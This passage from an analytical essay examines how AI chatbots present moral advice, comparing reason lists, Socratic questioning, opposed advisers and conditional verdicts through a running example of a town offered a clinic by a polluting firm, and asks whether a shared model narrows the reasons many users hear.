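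The effect of presentation order is more troubling. The researchers swapped the order of the two descriptions in each pair and compared the results at each level of severity. In 26 of 30 comparisons, either the ranking or the pattern of inconsistencies changed. Results for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the steadiest model, stayed the same at only three of six levels. In one comparison for xAI's Grok, swapping the order almost completely reversed the ranking. This suggests some rankings may not reflect moral weights at all, since a tendency to favour whichever description comes first could also produce a tidy ranking.

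When the researchers averaged each model's choices over all 12 sets, four of the five models had a consistent ranking, and the four rankings were nearly the same. But for GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the average ranking didn't match the ranking in any individual set. A company that published only averages could therefore make its model appear to have settled priorities, although a user who asks one question in one form may get an answer that reflects quite different priorities.

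The models had to answer without reasoning first. Huang found that reasoning reduced similar biases in models' verdicts, so wording may affect a chatbot less if it reasons before it replies. But if the weight it gives each reason does depend on wording, the emphasis in its list may depend on whether the council writes "accept or refuse" or "refuse or accept". Over many users these effects would partly cancel out and wouldn't push a whole population one way. They would still be bad for the individual council, because its advice would depend on how it happened to phrase the question.

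### Testing a list for balance

If people can't reliably notice a slant, someone else could check for it. The simplest check is to count the reasons on each side. It is cheap enough to run on thousands of replies, and it would catch an adviser that lists five reasons for accepting and one against. But consider two lists drawn from the six considerations about the clinic, with the weights used earlier:

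| | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for accepting | Treats the sick (+3), no other donor (+2) | Treats the sick (+3), no other donor (+2) |
| Reasons against | Victims object (−3), sets a precedent (−1) | Cleans the firm's reputation (−4), victims object (−3) |
| Total | +1 | −2 |
| Careful reader's conclusion | Accept | Refuse |

Both lists have two reasons on each side, so both pass a test that counts reasons, but only List B leads to the answer that all six considerations support. Counting can also penalise a fair adviser. If a clinic would save many lives and the only objection is to the colour of its sign, listing equal numbers of reasons for and against would make an easy question look hard.

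A better check might compare the list with one written by experts, such as a rubric like those in *MoReBench*. This can reveal a missing reason even if no reader would have thought of it. But Lists A and B also get the same score on this check, since each contains four of the six considerations. If weightier reasons earned more credit, List B would score higher, with 12 of the 15 points to List A's 9. The experts would then have to agree on the weights, and people who disagree about the clinic will often disagree about the weights too.

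Experts can overlook things too, especially local facts. A panel that has never visited the town may not know that the firm's owner is the mayor's brother. Checking a reply against the rubric also takes judgment. When Park and colleagues had two AI models sort 200 of the benchmark's dilemmas by the kind of values in conflict, the models disagreed on about one in seven. A company could train its model to mention every item on the rubric but describe the patients at much greater length than the victims.

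The third check is to show the list to people on each side and ask whether it presents their case fairly. Residents who want to refuse the money have a motive to look for omissions, and they can also object to the wording. This makes them better reviewers than the participants in the Hong Kong experiment, who had no stake in the cases and rated the persuasive chatbot about as highly as the neutral one.

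But both sides may approve of a list that leaves out something neither has thought of, such as how accepting the gift would affect a later claim for damages. Committed people may also call a fair list biased because it takes their opponents seriously. The check also depends on who counts as a side. If the auditors ask only supporters and opponents of the gift, they won't hear from people who would rather sue the firm, or from a town downstream that also depends on the council to fine it.

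Panels of people are too slow to check every reply, so companies may want AI systems to do it, but these can be unreliable. In the political study, Aldahoul and colleagues used three AI judges to classify replies as liberal, conservative or neutral. The judges' average agreement score was 0.38, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Moral questions could be harder to classify because they often lack two familiar camps.

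An auditor could instead measure how the list affects people. In the political study, the model that presented both sides left people's answers about the same as having no conversation did. But a fair list should change the minds of people who had overlooked something important, so an auditor who found no change couldn't tell whether the list was balanced or told people nothing new.

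## Ways of advising between a list of reasons and a verdict

A fair list of reasons is hard to write and check, so some philosophers and computer scientists have proposed changing the form of the advice. Each of their designs takes one choice away from the adviser, such as which values count or who speaks first, but the adviser still makes other choices. Researchers have hardly tested these designs on moral questions, so the support for them is mostly argument.

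### Asking questions

A Socratic adviser mostly asks questions, which gives users less to take on trust. Landes and colleagues favour a version that the philosophers Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed, which doesn't work from a preset list of values. It supplies facts, asks users to clarify their terms, points out gaps in their logic, warns them about biases and helps them carry out what they decide. A conversation about the clinic might go like this:

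1. A councillor writes that the town should accept because sick people need a clinic.
2. The system asks whether that is her only reason, and what she means by "need" when there is a doctor an hour away.
3. She adds that the firm has stopped polluting. The system asks how she knows and shows her the latest inspection report.
4. It asks why she would accept this gift when she voted against one from a tobacco company last year.
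5. She makes up her mind, and it suggests terms for an agreement with the firm.

Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that AI could do more than human teaching to improve people morally only if it built up their capacity to decide for themselves, instead of aiming directly at their behaviour. The tobacco question might build that capacity, because if the councillor can explain why the two gifts differ, she can apply the same distinction to the brewery's sports hall.

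But the adviser still chooses whom to question and how hard. Suppose 100 residents start evenly divided, and each awkward question changes the minds of one in ten people who hear it. An adviser that leans towards accepting asks each opponent five questions and each supporter one. About 20 opponents and 5 supporters change their minds, so about 65 residents end up in favour. If the adviser leaned the other way, about 35 would. The adviser's leaning therefore changes the result by about 30 points, even if every question is reasonable. In the Hong Kong experiment by Teng and colleagues, the chatbot had instructions to make its points through questions and comparisons, and people's moral ratings still shifted.

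An auditor can test for this kind of lean fairly easily by starting one conversation with "We should accept" and another with "We should refuse", then comparing the questions that follow. Users' patience may be a bigger problem. Landes and colleagues admit that having your inconsistencies pointed out can be infuriating, and a councillor who stops after the second question has heard only the questions the adviser put first.

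### Starting from the user's own principles

A Socratic adviser may still favour some values over others through the questions it asks. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) proposes that the user supply the values. In one example, someone wants to recycle a cup but doesn't know what it is made of or where the contents of each bin go. She has the right values for the task and lacks only information, which software could gather faster than she can.

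For the clinic, their adviser would work roughly as follows:

1. It asks the council what it would consider right in various cases, such as selling the name of a park, and works out a set of rules from the answers. Alternatively, the council picks its principles from a menu.
2. It gathers the facts that matter according to those rules.
3. It ranks the options by how well each one fits the rules, and marks the best.

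An adviser that consistently applied people's stated principles could help them see where they fail to live up to their own standards. For example, Giubilini and Savulescu cite evidence that racist intuitions can distort the judgments of people committed to equality.

It is less useful when the principles are incomplete. Suppose the council's answers never mention what a gift does for the giver, so its rules give the firm's reputation no weight. The other five considerations add up to +3, and the adviser recommends accepting. This advice repeats the council's own mistake, which shows that low steering doesn't guarantee good advice. An experiment would find no steering here, because advisers of either lean would have reached the same answer from the same rules.

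Giubilini and Savulescu reply that the adviser's answers will sometimes seem wrong to the user, who will then reconsider. They describe a utilitarian whose adviser tells her to give most of her income to charity. She might decide that she should give more, settle for a third of her income instead of half, or conclude that she isn't a utilitarian after all. Philosophers call the goal of this process reflective equilibrium, in which a person's principles and her judgments about cases fit together. But only a surprising answer starts this process, and "accept" wouldn't surprise a council that had overlooked the firm's reputation. Landes and colleagues add that people tend to think their own values better than other people's, so they may put too much trust in an adviser built on those values. They may also feel that they finished the moral work when they set up the adviser.

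iSAGE, a later proposal that Landes and colleagues describe, would train a language model on a person's own views and past decisions, so that it could show her how her values have changed and whether her choices fit them. That could prompt more reflection than a fixed ranking does. But her past decisions would include mistakes, and the system would have to guess which ones they were.

The adviser's lean can also return through the menu or the opening questions. Giubilini and Savulescu want moral experts to set some basic limits, such as no advice to kill or steal. Few people would object to those, but a rule against taking money from wrongdoers would settle the clinic question before the council said anything. Giubilini and Savulescu also hope the adviser will eventually suggest other values and become "perhaps even persuader", and its own choice of reasons would then matter again.

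### Getting the user's answer first

An adviser that speaks first largely decides what the discussion is about. To avoid this, it can wait until the people it advises have written down an answer and their reasons. The investment assistant built by Reicherts and colleagues does this. It returns users' written reasoning with its own comments inserted in bold.

The council might write, "We should accept, because patients travel an hour and nobody else has offered." After the first reason, the system could add that a weekly minibus would also help. After the second, it could ask how many charities the council has approached. At the end, it could point out that the council hasn't mentioned the firm's name on the building in its draft.

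Reicherts and colleagues call this reasoning forward to a solution, whereas someone who receives a recommendation has to reason backward from it. Their participants found that the comments fitted into their thinking better than recommendations did. A written answer also gives the council its own view to check against the adviser's verdict.

Advice can sway people even after they have judged a dilemma for themselves, as it did in the AdviceAI experiment. But they may not learn from it. In Gajos and Mamykina's nutrition experiment, people learned nothing extra from a recommendation that came after their own decisions. Comments on the council's reasons may therefore be more useful than a verdict given after it has decided.

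The design also makes one problem worse, because a model that has seen the council's answer may simply agree with it, as the model in Frantzi and colleagues' experiment usually did when it had no assigned view. One remedy is for both sides to state their views first. Reicherts and colleagues mention a system by Ma and colleagues in which the person and the AI do this before discussing where they differ. The council could do something similar by asking its question in a new chat that doesn't contain its draft. The answer would then be independent of the draft, though the council would still be tempted to defer to it.

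### One adviser for each side

Another way to fill the gaps in one adviser's list is to consult a second adviser that argues for the other side. The council could arrange this as follows:

1. It gives two systems the same documents and asks one to argue for accepting and the other for refusing.
2. Each writes its case without seeing the other's.
3. Each then answers the strongest point in the other's case.
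4. Half the councillors read the case for accepting first, and the other half read the case for refusing first.

Suppose, as before, that a councillor has a 0.3 chance of thinking of the firm's reputation unaided, and that the adviser arguing for refusal has a 0.9 chance of mentioning it. If these chances are independent, the probability that she never considers it falls from 0.7 to 0.7 × 0.1, or 0.07. The councillors also know which way each adviser leans, so they know what to be suspicious of.

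No published experiment seems to have tested opposed moral advisers. The most relevant result is Wolff's finding that people turned to the content of the advice when a human and an AI disagreed. Reicherts and colleagues also mention a devil's advocate by Chiang and colleagues, a model that argues against an AI's recommendation or a group's majority. If five of the seven councillors wanted to accept, it would argue for refusing. This might be enough for a council whose members already know the case for accepting.

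The advisers should be equally skilled, since Cheng and You found that stronger models were more persuasive. Using the same model for both would make them equally skilled, but they would then overlook the same things. Neither is likely to bring up suing the firm, because the council has asked them about accepting and refusing. Giving each side equal space can also make an easy question look close, just as listing equal numbers of reasons can.

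### Conditional verdicts

Two opposed cases show the council more of the reasons, but not how to weigh them. A conditional verdict, such as "If the victims' objection matters more to you than the clinic, refuse," gives the conclusion that follows from a particular weighting and leaves the weighting to the user. Giubilini and Savulescu point out that any "you ought to do x" from their adviser could be restated as a conditional beginning "if these are your principles". Stating the condition reminds users that the conclusion depends on it.

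The numbers from the clinic example show exactly where the conclusion changes. Let c be the weight a councillor gives to treating the sick, and v the weight she gives to the victims' objection. The other four considerations are the lack of another donor (+2), the absence of new harm (+2), the firm's reputation (−4) and the precedent (−1), which add up to −1. So:

total = c − v − 1

She should accept only if the clinic outweighs the victims' objection by more than 1. The correct weight for each is 3, so the total is −1 and she should refuse. The conclusion changes if she lowers the objection below 2 or raises the clinic above 4 while leaving the other weight at 3.

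The example sentence is therefore true but easy to misread, because many people will take it to imply that they should accept if the clinic matters more to them. A councillor who gave the clinic 3.5 and the objection 3 would then accept, although her total is −0.5. A safer wording would be "Accept only if the clinic matters clearly more to you than the victims' objection."

The adviser's lean still affects its advice through the considerations that it doesn't put to the council. The table shows what happens when only its treatment of the firm's reputation changes. The last column assumes that residents' values of c − v are spread evenly from −5 to +5. It also assumes that everyone applies the condition correctly but nobody notices how the adviser has treated the firm's reputation.

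| Weight the adviser gives the reputation | Condition for accepting | Residents who accept |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | The clinic outweighs the objection by more than 1 | 40% |
| −2 | The objection outweighs the clinic by less than 1, or not at all | 60% |
| Left out | The objection outweighs the clinic by less than 3, or not at all | 80% |

Leaving out the reputation raises acceptance by 40 points, whereas opposite bare verdicts would produce a 100-point difference if everyone followed them. The conditional verdict steers people less because those whose values strongly favor one option reach the same answer with either adviser. It works less well for people who haven't decided how much weight to give each consideration, since they may ask the adviser to decide that too.

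Conditions can also concern facts. If the firm agreed to leave its name off the building, it would gain nothing for its reputation, and the total would rise to +3. "Accept if the firm gives up the name" is therefore good advice, and it gives the council something to negotiate. If the victims withdrew their objection, the total would be +2, so the council also has a reason to talk to them.

People don't think about a clinic in units, so the adviser would have to express the weights through comparisons. For example, the adviser could remind the council that the council had once turned down a playground because the neighbours objected, and ask whether the victims' objection counts for at least as much. The adviser would also have to choose which comparisons to include, because six considerations make 15 pairs and a reply with 15 conditions would be useless. It should probably include a pair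 that residents disagree about and that could change the answer, but choosing the pair gives the adviser some influence again.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The version of 29 October 2026, which OpenAI introduced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, has five underlying values. One is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new principle about helping users reach their own understanding and decisions.

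Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes OpenAI's warning that a model undermines human agency by "substituting its own judgment" when it privately decides what someone "really" wants, or what society should choose in future. But OpenAI also wants the model to raise consequences that people have overlooked. If someone might regret sending an angry email, the model can mention this and help them reflect. It should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

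Of the designs above, this one comes closest to getting the user's answer first. The person arrives with a plan, the model adds what the plan leaves out, and the person decides. The passage also limits advice based on inferred values, since a system like iSAGE could easily treat its model of the council as the council's own choice. The passage doesn't specify which overlooked consequences to raise, so the model still selects the reasons.

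Newsroom America describes the new guidance on agency as a default, and Mowshowitz notes that users can override defaults, so a councillor who insists on a verdict can probably get one. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to show what the model should do in difficult cases. The clinic would be a harder example than an angry email. KIberblick quotes OpenAI's concession that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

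Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026 version), in which the company says it wants a model that is exceptionally helpful while also being "honest, thoughtful, and caring about the world". On its website, Anthropic calls the document the "final authority" on its vision for Claude, and it too admits that the model's behaviour may fall short. According to independent notes on the document, also titled *Claude's Constitution*, Claude should be truthful and calibrated, should not deceive or manipulate, and should avoid epistemic cowardice (giving vague answers to escape controversy). The notes also report that Anthropic considers excessive caution as real a risk as harm.

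These norms count against a deliberately slanted list of reasons and against a balanced list given only to dodge the question. Of the designs here, the norms probably fit a conditional verdict best. It gives the council a definite answer for each way of weighing the clinic against the victims' objection, and a councillor who disagrees can see which weight to dispute.

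## Whether the answer changes when one adviser serves very many people

When a company decides how its chatbot gives moral advice, it decides for all of the chatbot's users at once. If thousands of towns ask the same model about gifts from polluters, a reason it leaves out could be missing from thousands of debates. That would matter most for decisions that can't be reversed.

### The long reflection

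The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill think humanity should make itself safe before it settles what it ultimately values. Ord's plan, quoted in *What is existential security*, has three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. Then, in what Ord calls the Long Reflection, it takes its time to work out which future would be best. Finally, it tries to bring that future about. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) collects interviews in which MacAskill suggests that the Long Reflection might take tens of thousands of years, or even a million.

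The main argument for waiting is that people have often been confident in moral views that were wrong. MacAskill's example is Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. Ord (2020), in *The Long Reflection*, observes that persecution has declined over the centuries but that even the most progressive countries have a long way to go. A society that permanently locked in its values today would probably lock in some terrible mistakes too.

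A long reflection can correct such mistakes only if people change their minds for good reasons and can still act on the change. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill lists both conditions among the features of a society on course for a very good future. Such a society would keep many options open and organise debate so that better arguments win out over time. Even a very long debate would achieve little if people only repeated an adviser's verdict, because nobody would hear the arguments.

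In the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, MacAskill says that AI systems should do moral philosophy and offer arguments, while people judge what is right and wrong. This role for AI resembles reasons-only advice. He would also accept a very gradual transfer of decisions to AI, but he thinks it would be "reckless" to tell AI systems to work out what is right and then do it.

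In the same interview, MacAskill says that if there is a correct moral view, he hopes well-informed people with enough time would converge on it. If they didn't, he would be more inclined to doubt that there is one. But convergence is good evidence only if people reached their conclusions at least partly independently. An adviser trained only on the writings of ancient slave owners would probably have left the slaves' interests off every list. Its users might all have agreed about slavery, but their agreement would not have been evidence that they were right.

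MacAskill doubts that events will go as he hopes. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA also quotes, thinks most future suffering would come from things unexpectedly passing a point of no return rather than from careful people choosing badly. A gradual narrowing of the reasons people hear could contribute to such an outcome without anyone intending it.

### One omission in a thousand towns

Suppose that 1,000 towns receive offers like the one for the clinic, and that accepting might weaken a later claim for damages. Each town could ask its own adviser, or they could all use the same one. Any adviser has a 0.1 chance of failing to mention this risk, and separate advisers fail independently of one another.

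| | 1,000 independent advisers | One shared adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of towns not told | 100 | 100 |
| What usually happens | Between about 80 and 120 towns aren't told | Every town is told (90%) or none is (10%) |
| Chance that no town is told | 0.1¹⁰⁰⁰, or practically zero | 10% |

Both arrangements inform the same number of towns on average, and the shared adviser informs more nine times out of ten. But towns can correct an omission more easily when their advisers are independent. A town that wasn't told can ask five others, and the chance that none of them was told either is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. When the shared adviser leaves the point out, asking other towns helps only if somebody there thought of it unaided.

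If a reason is obvious, some town will think of it. If each of the 1,000 towns has a 0.3 chance of thinking of the firm's reputation, some almost certainly will. But if each has only a 0.001 chance of thinking of the claim for damages, there is about a 37 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) that none will. A town that does think of it can then make a large difference by telling the others. In his interview, MacAskill credits the philosopher Peter Singer's ideas about distant strangers and animals with changing the beliefs and actions of probably tens of thousands of people.

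The example also assumes that the shared adviser gives every town the same list, whereas a chatbot writes a new reply each time. If one model randomly mentions damages in nine replies out of ten, it works like the 1,000 independent advisers, so the danger comes from reasons it hardly ever mentions.

Using several models helps only if they omit different things. If five models each have a 10 percent chance of leaving out a point, independently of one another, all five will leave it out one time in 100,000. But if half of that chance comes from a gap in training material that they share, all five will leave it out about 5 percent of the time, which is 5,000 times as often.

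### How similar the models' reasons are

Models from different companies seem to share many of their gaps. In *Argument Collapse*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2026) compared essays by five models with 1,039 essays that people had written for 195 *New York Times* debates. Within a debate, 65.3 percent of the human writers' main arguments were unique, meaning that no other human writer made much the same argument. The figure for the models was 3.4 percent. When the question was whether Americans are too obsessed with cleanliness, all five models typically argued for keeping basic hygiene and giving up the pursuit of sterility. Only two of the nine human writers argued this.

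That comparison exaggerates the difference. The researchers used one representative argument for each model, which hides any variation between its replies. The newspaper's editors also invited the writers, and probably wanted people who would disagree.

A second test is closer to asking for a list of reasons. The researchers told each model to write a set of essays that were as different from one another as possible. A typical model covered 50 to 55 percent of the distinct human arguments, and the five together covered 73.9 percent. If their omissions had been independent, the five would have covered about 97 percent. Together, the models included almost every argument that several people had made, but missed about a third of those that only one person had made, which are the ones a town is least likely to think of for itself.

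Models also resemble one another more than people do in the principles they choose for moral cases. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to judge short cases and choose the principles behind their judgments from a list of ten. They measured the overlap between two respondents as the number of principles both chose divided by the number at least one chose. For everyday wrongs, the average overlap was 0.69 between leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and 0.42 between people. For cases about whether an excuse releases someone from a duty, it was 0.48 between models and 0.27 between people.

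In the cases about excuses, people cited promise-keeping more than any other principle, while the models cited it much less. An omission like this could push all users in the same direction. Comparing only verdicts would not have revealed it, because across the whole study each of the three models agreed with the majority of people on 88 or 89 percent of cases. But only five people took part, all with a broadly Central European background, so other groups might cite promises less.

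*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) found a similar narrowness in 1,618 dilemmas from an online advice forum. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6 percent of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2 percent for people's ten most common. The gap was especially wide in the dilemmas that divided people most. A few models can be expected to repeat the same values more than a crowd of commenters does, but users who all consult those models would get that repetition. The models are now old, and prompting them with sets of values drawn from people's comments lowered the share of their ten most common values from 81.6 to 51.3 percent.

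Other studies emphasise differences between models. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) tested 14 models on 27 dilemmas and found distinct ethical patterns for each provider. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also found that providers' models weight moral concerns differently, though from a small sample. The models could still share omissions, since two models can weigh the same reasons differently and both leave out the same others. Similarly, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in *One Model, Many Morals* that changing the language changed models' judgments, but utilitarian reasoning dominated in five of the six languages.

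Training may make the models more alike. Kim and colleagues tested six automated evaluators, including some trained on human preferences. All six tended to prefer essays with common arguments to essays with unique ones. A company that rewarded its model based on such evaluators' scores could unintentionally teach it to avoid unusual reasons.

### What happens to people's own arguments

If models offer similar reasons, the people who use them may start to do so too. *PersonaMail* (2026) describes an experiment in which people wrote argumentative essays with or without InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. The essays written with its help were more alike in both ideas and wording.

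Each person's range of ideas can grow while everyone's combined range shrinks. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment in which ChatGPT users each came up with more ideas, but different users' ideas were more similar because the model had suggested much the same things to all of them. A councillor who got six reasons from a chatbot would be right to feel that it had broadened her thinking, but she couldn't tell from her own case that it had given councillors elsewhere the same six.

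AI use may also make people's writing less opinionated. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports a study in which people wrote about whether money buys happiness. The share of neutral essays was 68.9 percent higher among those who relied heavily on a model than among those who had none. The heavy users may not have become neutral themselves, because the model wrote much of the text. But other people read the text, so a town's debate could include less dissent even if no resident had changed her mind.

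An AI system can also widen a debate when it is designed to. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, put people in groups of four or five to discuss the use of AI in healthcare for ten minutes. In some groups, a bot compared the conversation with a prepared list of arguments and raised a missing one at three points. When the bot appeared as a moderator, groups mentioned an average of 16.2 distinct arguments in the first experiment, compared with 14.7 without it, and 17.4 in the second, compared with 15.4. Part of the increase may just be people replying to the bot. In the second experiment, the bot had no clear effect when it appeared as an ordinary participant.

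Two features of the bot would suit a shared moral adviser. It chose at random among the missing arguments, so it didn't give every group the same ones. Its list of arguments came from a survey of 66 experts rather than from a model, though the bot still couldn't have given any group an argument that all 66 had overlooked.

Models can also suggest reasons that experts miss. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, re-examined the expert rubrics in *MoReBench*. On a sample of 100 cases, three leading models' ordinary answers scored 68 to 72 percent against the experts' points. When the models were asked to write rubrics instead, those rubrics captured 84 to 89 percent of the experts' points. In a separate comparison, points found only in the models' rubrics outnumbered points found only in the experts' by more than two to one.

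Well over half of the models' extra points were about framing, practical wisdom or uncertainty rather than what was at stake in the case. But the models also raised deception or manipulation 185 times when the experts hadn't, while the experts raised it 23 times when the models hadn't. The scores for captured points may be generous, because a small, older Llama model scored higher than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Still, the result suggests that models can give many reasons they don't usually mention. A council that asks for every consideration a good analysis should cover will probably get more of them than one that only asks what to do.

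### Shared verdicts and shared omissions

If a popular model told all 1,000 towns to accept, a newspaper could report it and the firms' victims could object. They might raise the point about damages, since people who dispute a verdict look for arguments against it. But if the model gave the towns 1,000 lists of reasons that left out that point, nobody could complain about the omission until someone had thought of the point. The openness argument for verdicts is therefore stronger for a whole society than for one council, because a single critic who spots a problem can alert everyone.

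Lists can also make agreement look more independent than it is. If 800 councils read similar lists and vote to accept, the next council may treat their votes as 800 separate judgments. If all 800 had openly followed the same recommendation, the next council could more easily see that they might all be repeating one mistake.

On the other hand, a shared verdict can do a lot of damage before critics respond, and some towns will already have signed agreements by then. Reasons also make it easier to correct many decisions at once. If a court ruled that accepting a gift doesn't weaken a claim for damages, every council that had refused one for fear of losing its claim would know to reconsider.

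A verdict with reasons also has this advantage, but neither form of advice makes up for a reason that the model never mentions. When one adviser serves very many people, the range of reasons it gives may therefore matter more than whether it ends with a verdict.

### Measuring the range of reasons

Researchers could measure whether that range is widening or narrowing, starting with the models. They could ask each model the same question hundreds of times in different words and record how often it gives each reason. This would separate the reasons it sometimes omits from those it never gives. They could then check whether different models omit the same reasons. If two models each leave out 10 percent of the reasons on a reference list, and their omissions are independent, about 1 percent of the reasons should be missing from both. If 8 percent are missing from both, the second model gives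 only a fifth of the reasons the first left out.

The reference list has to come from somewhere other than the models. It could draw on residents, victims, experts and older writing, and it should include reasons that only one person raised.

Researchers should also track the reasons people give, for example in council minutes and letters to newspapers, using samples of the same size each year. A simple count can mislead, because a reason may survive in a few letters after almost everyone has stopped mentioning it. Entropy, which Russo and colleagues used, also reflects how evenly people spread their attention:

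H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of all mentions that go to reason i, and eᴴ is the effective number of reasons. If ten reasons each get 10 percent of the mentions, the effective number is ten. If one gets 91 percent and the other nine get 1 percent each, it is about 1.6, although people still mention all ten. Researchers should calculate eᴴ for individuals as well as for the whole population, since the two can move in opposite directions.

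A fall in the effective number of reasons isn't always bad, because people may have dropped reasons that were false or irrelevant. Researchers could test this by showing the dropped reasons to people who have already reached a conclusion. If hardly anyone reconsiders, little of value may have been lost, but if many councillors change their votes on learning about the claim for damages, their advisers left out something that mattered to them.
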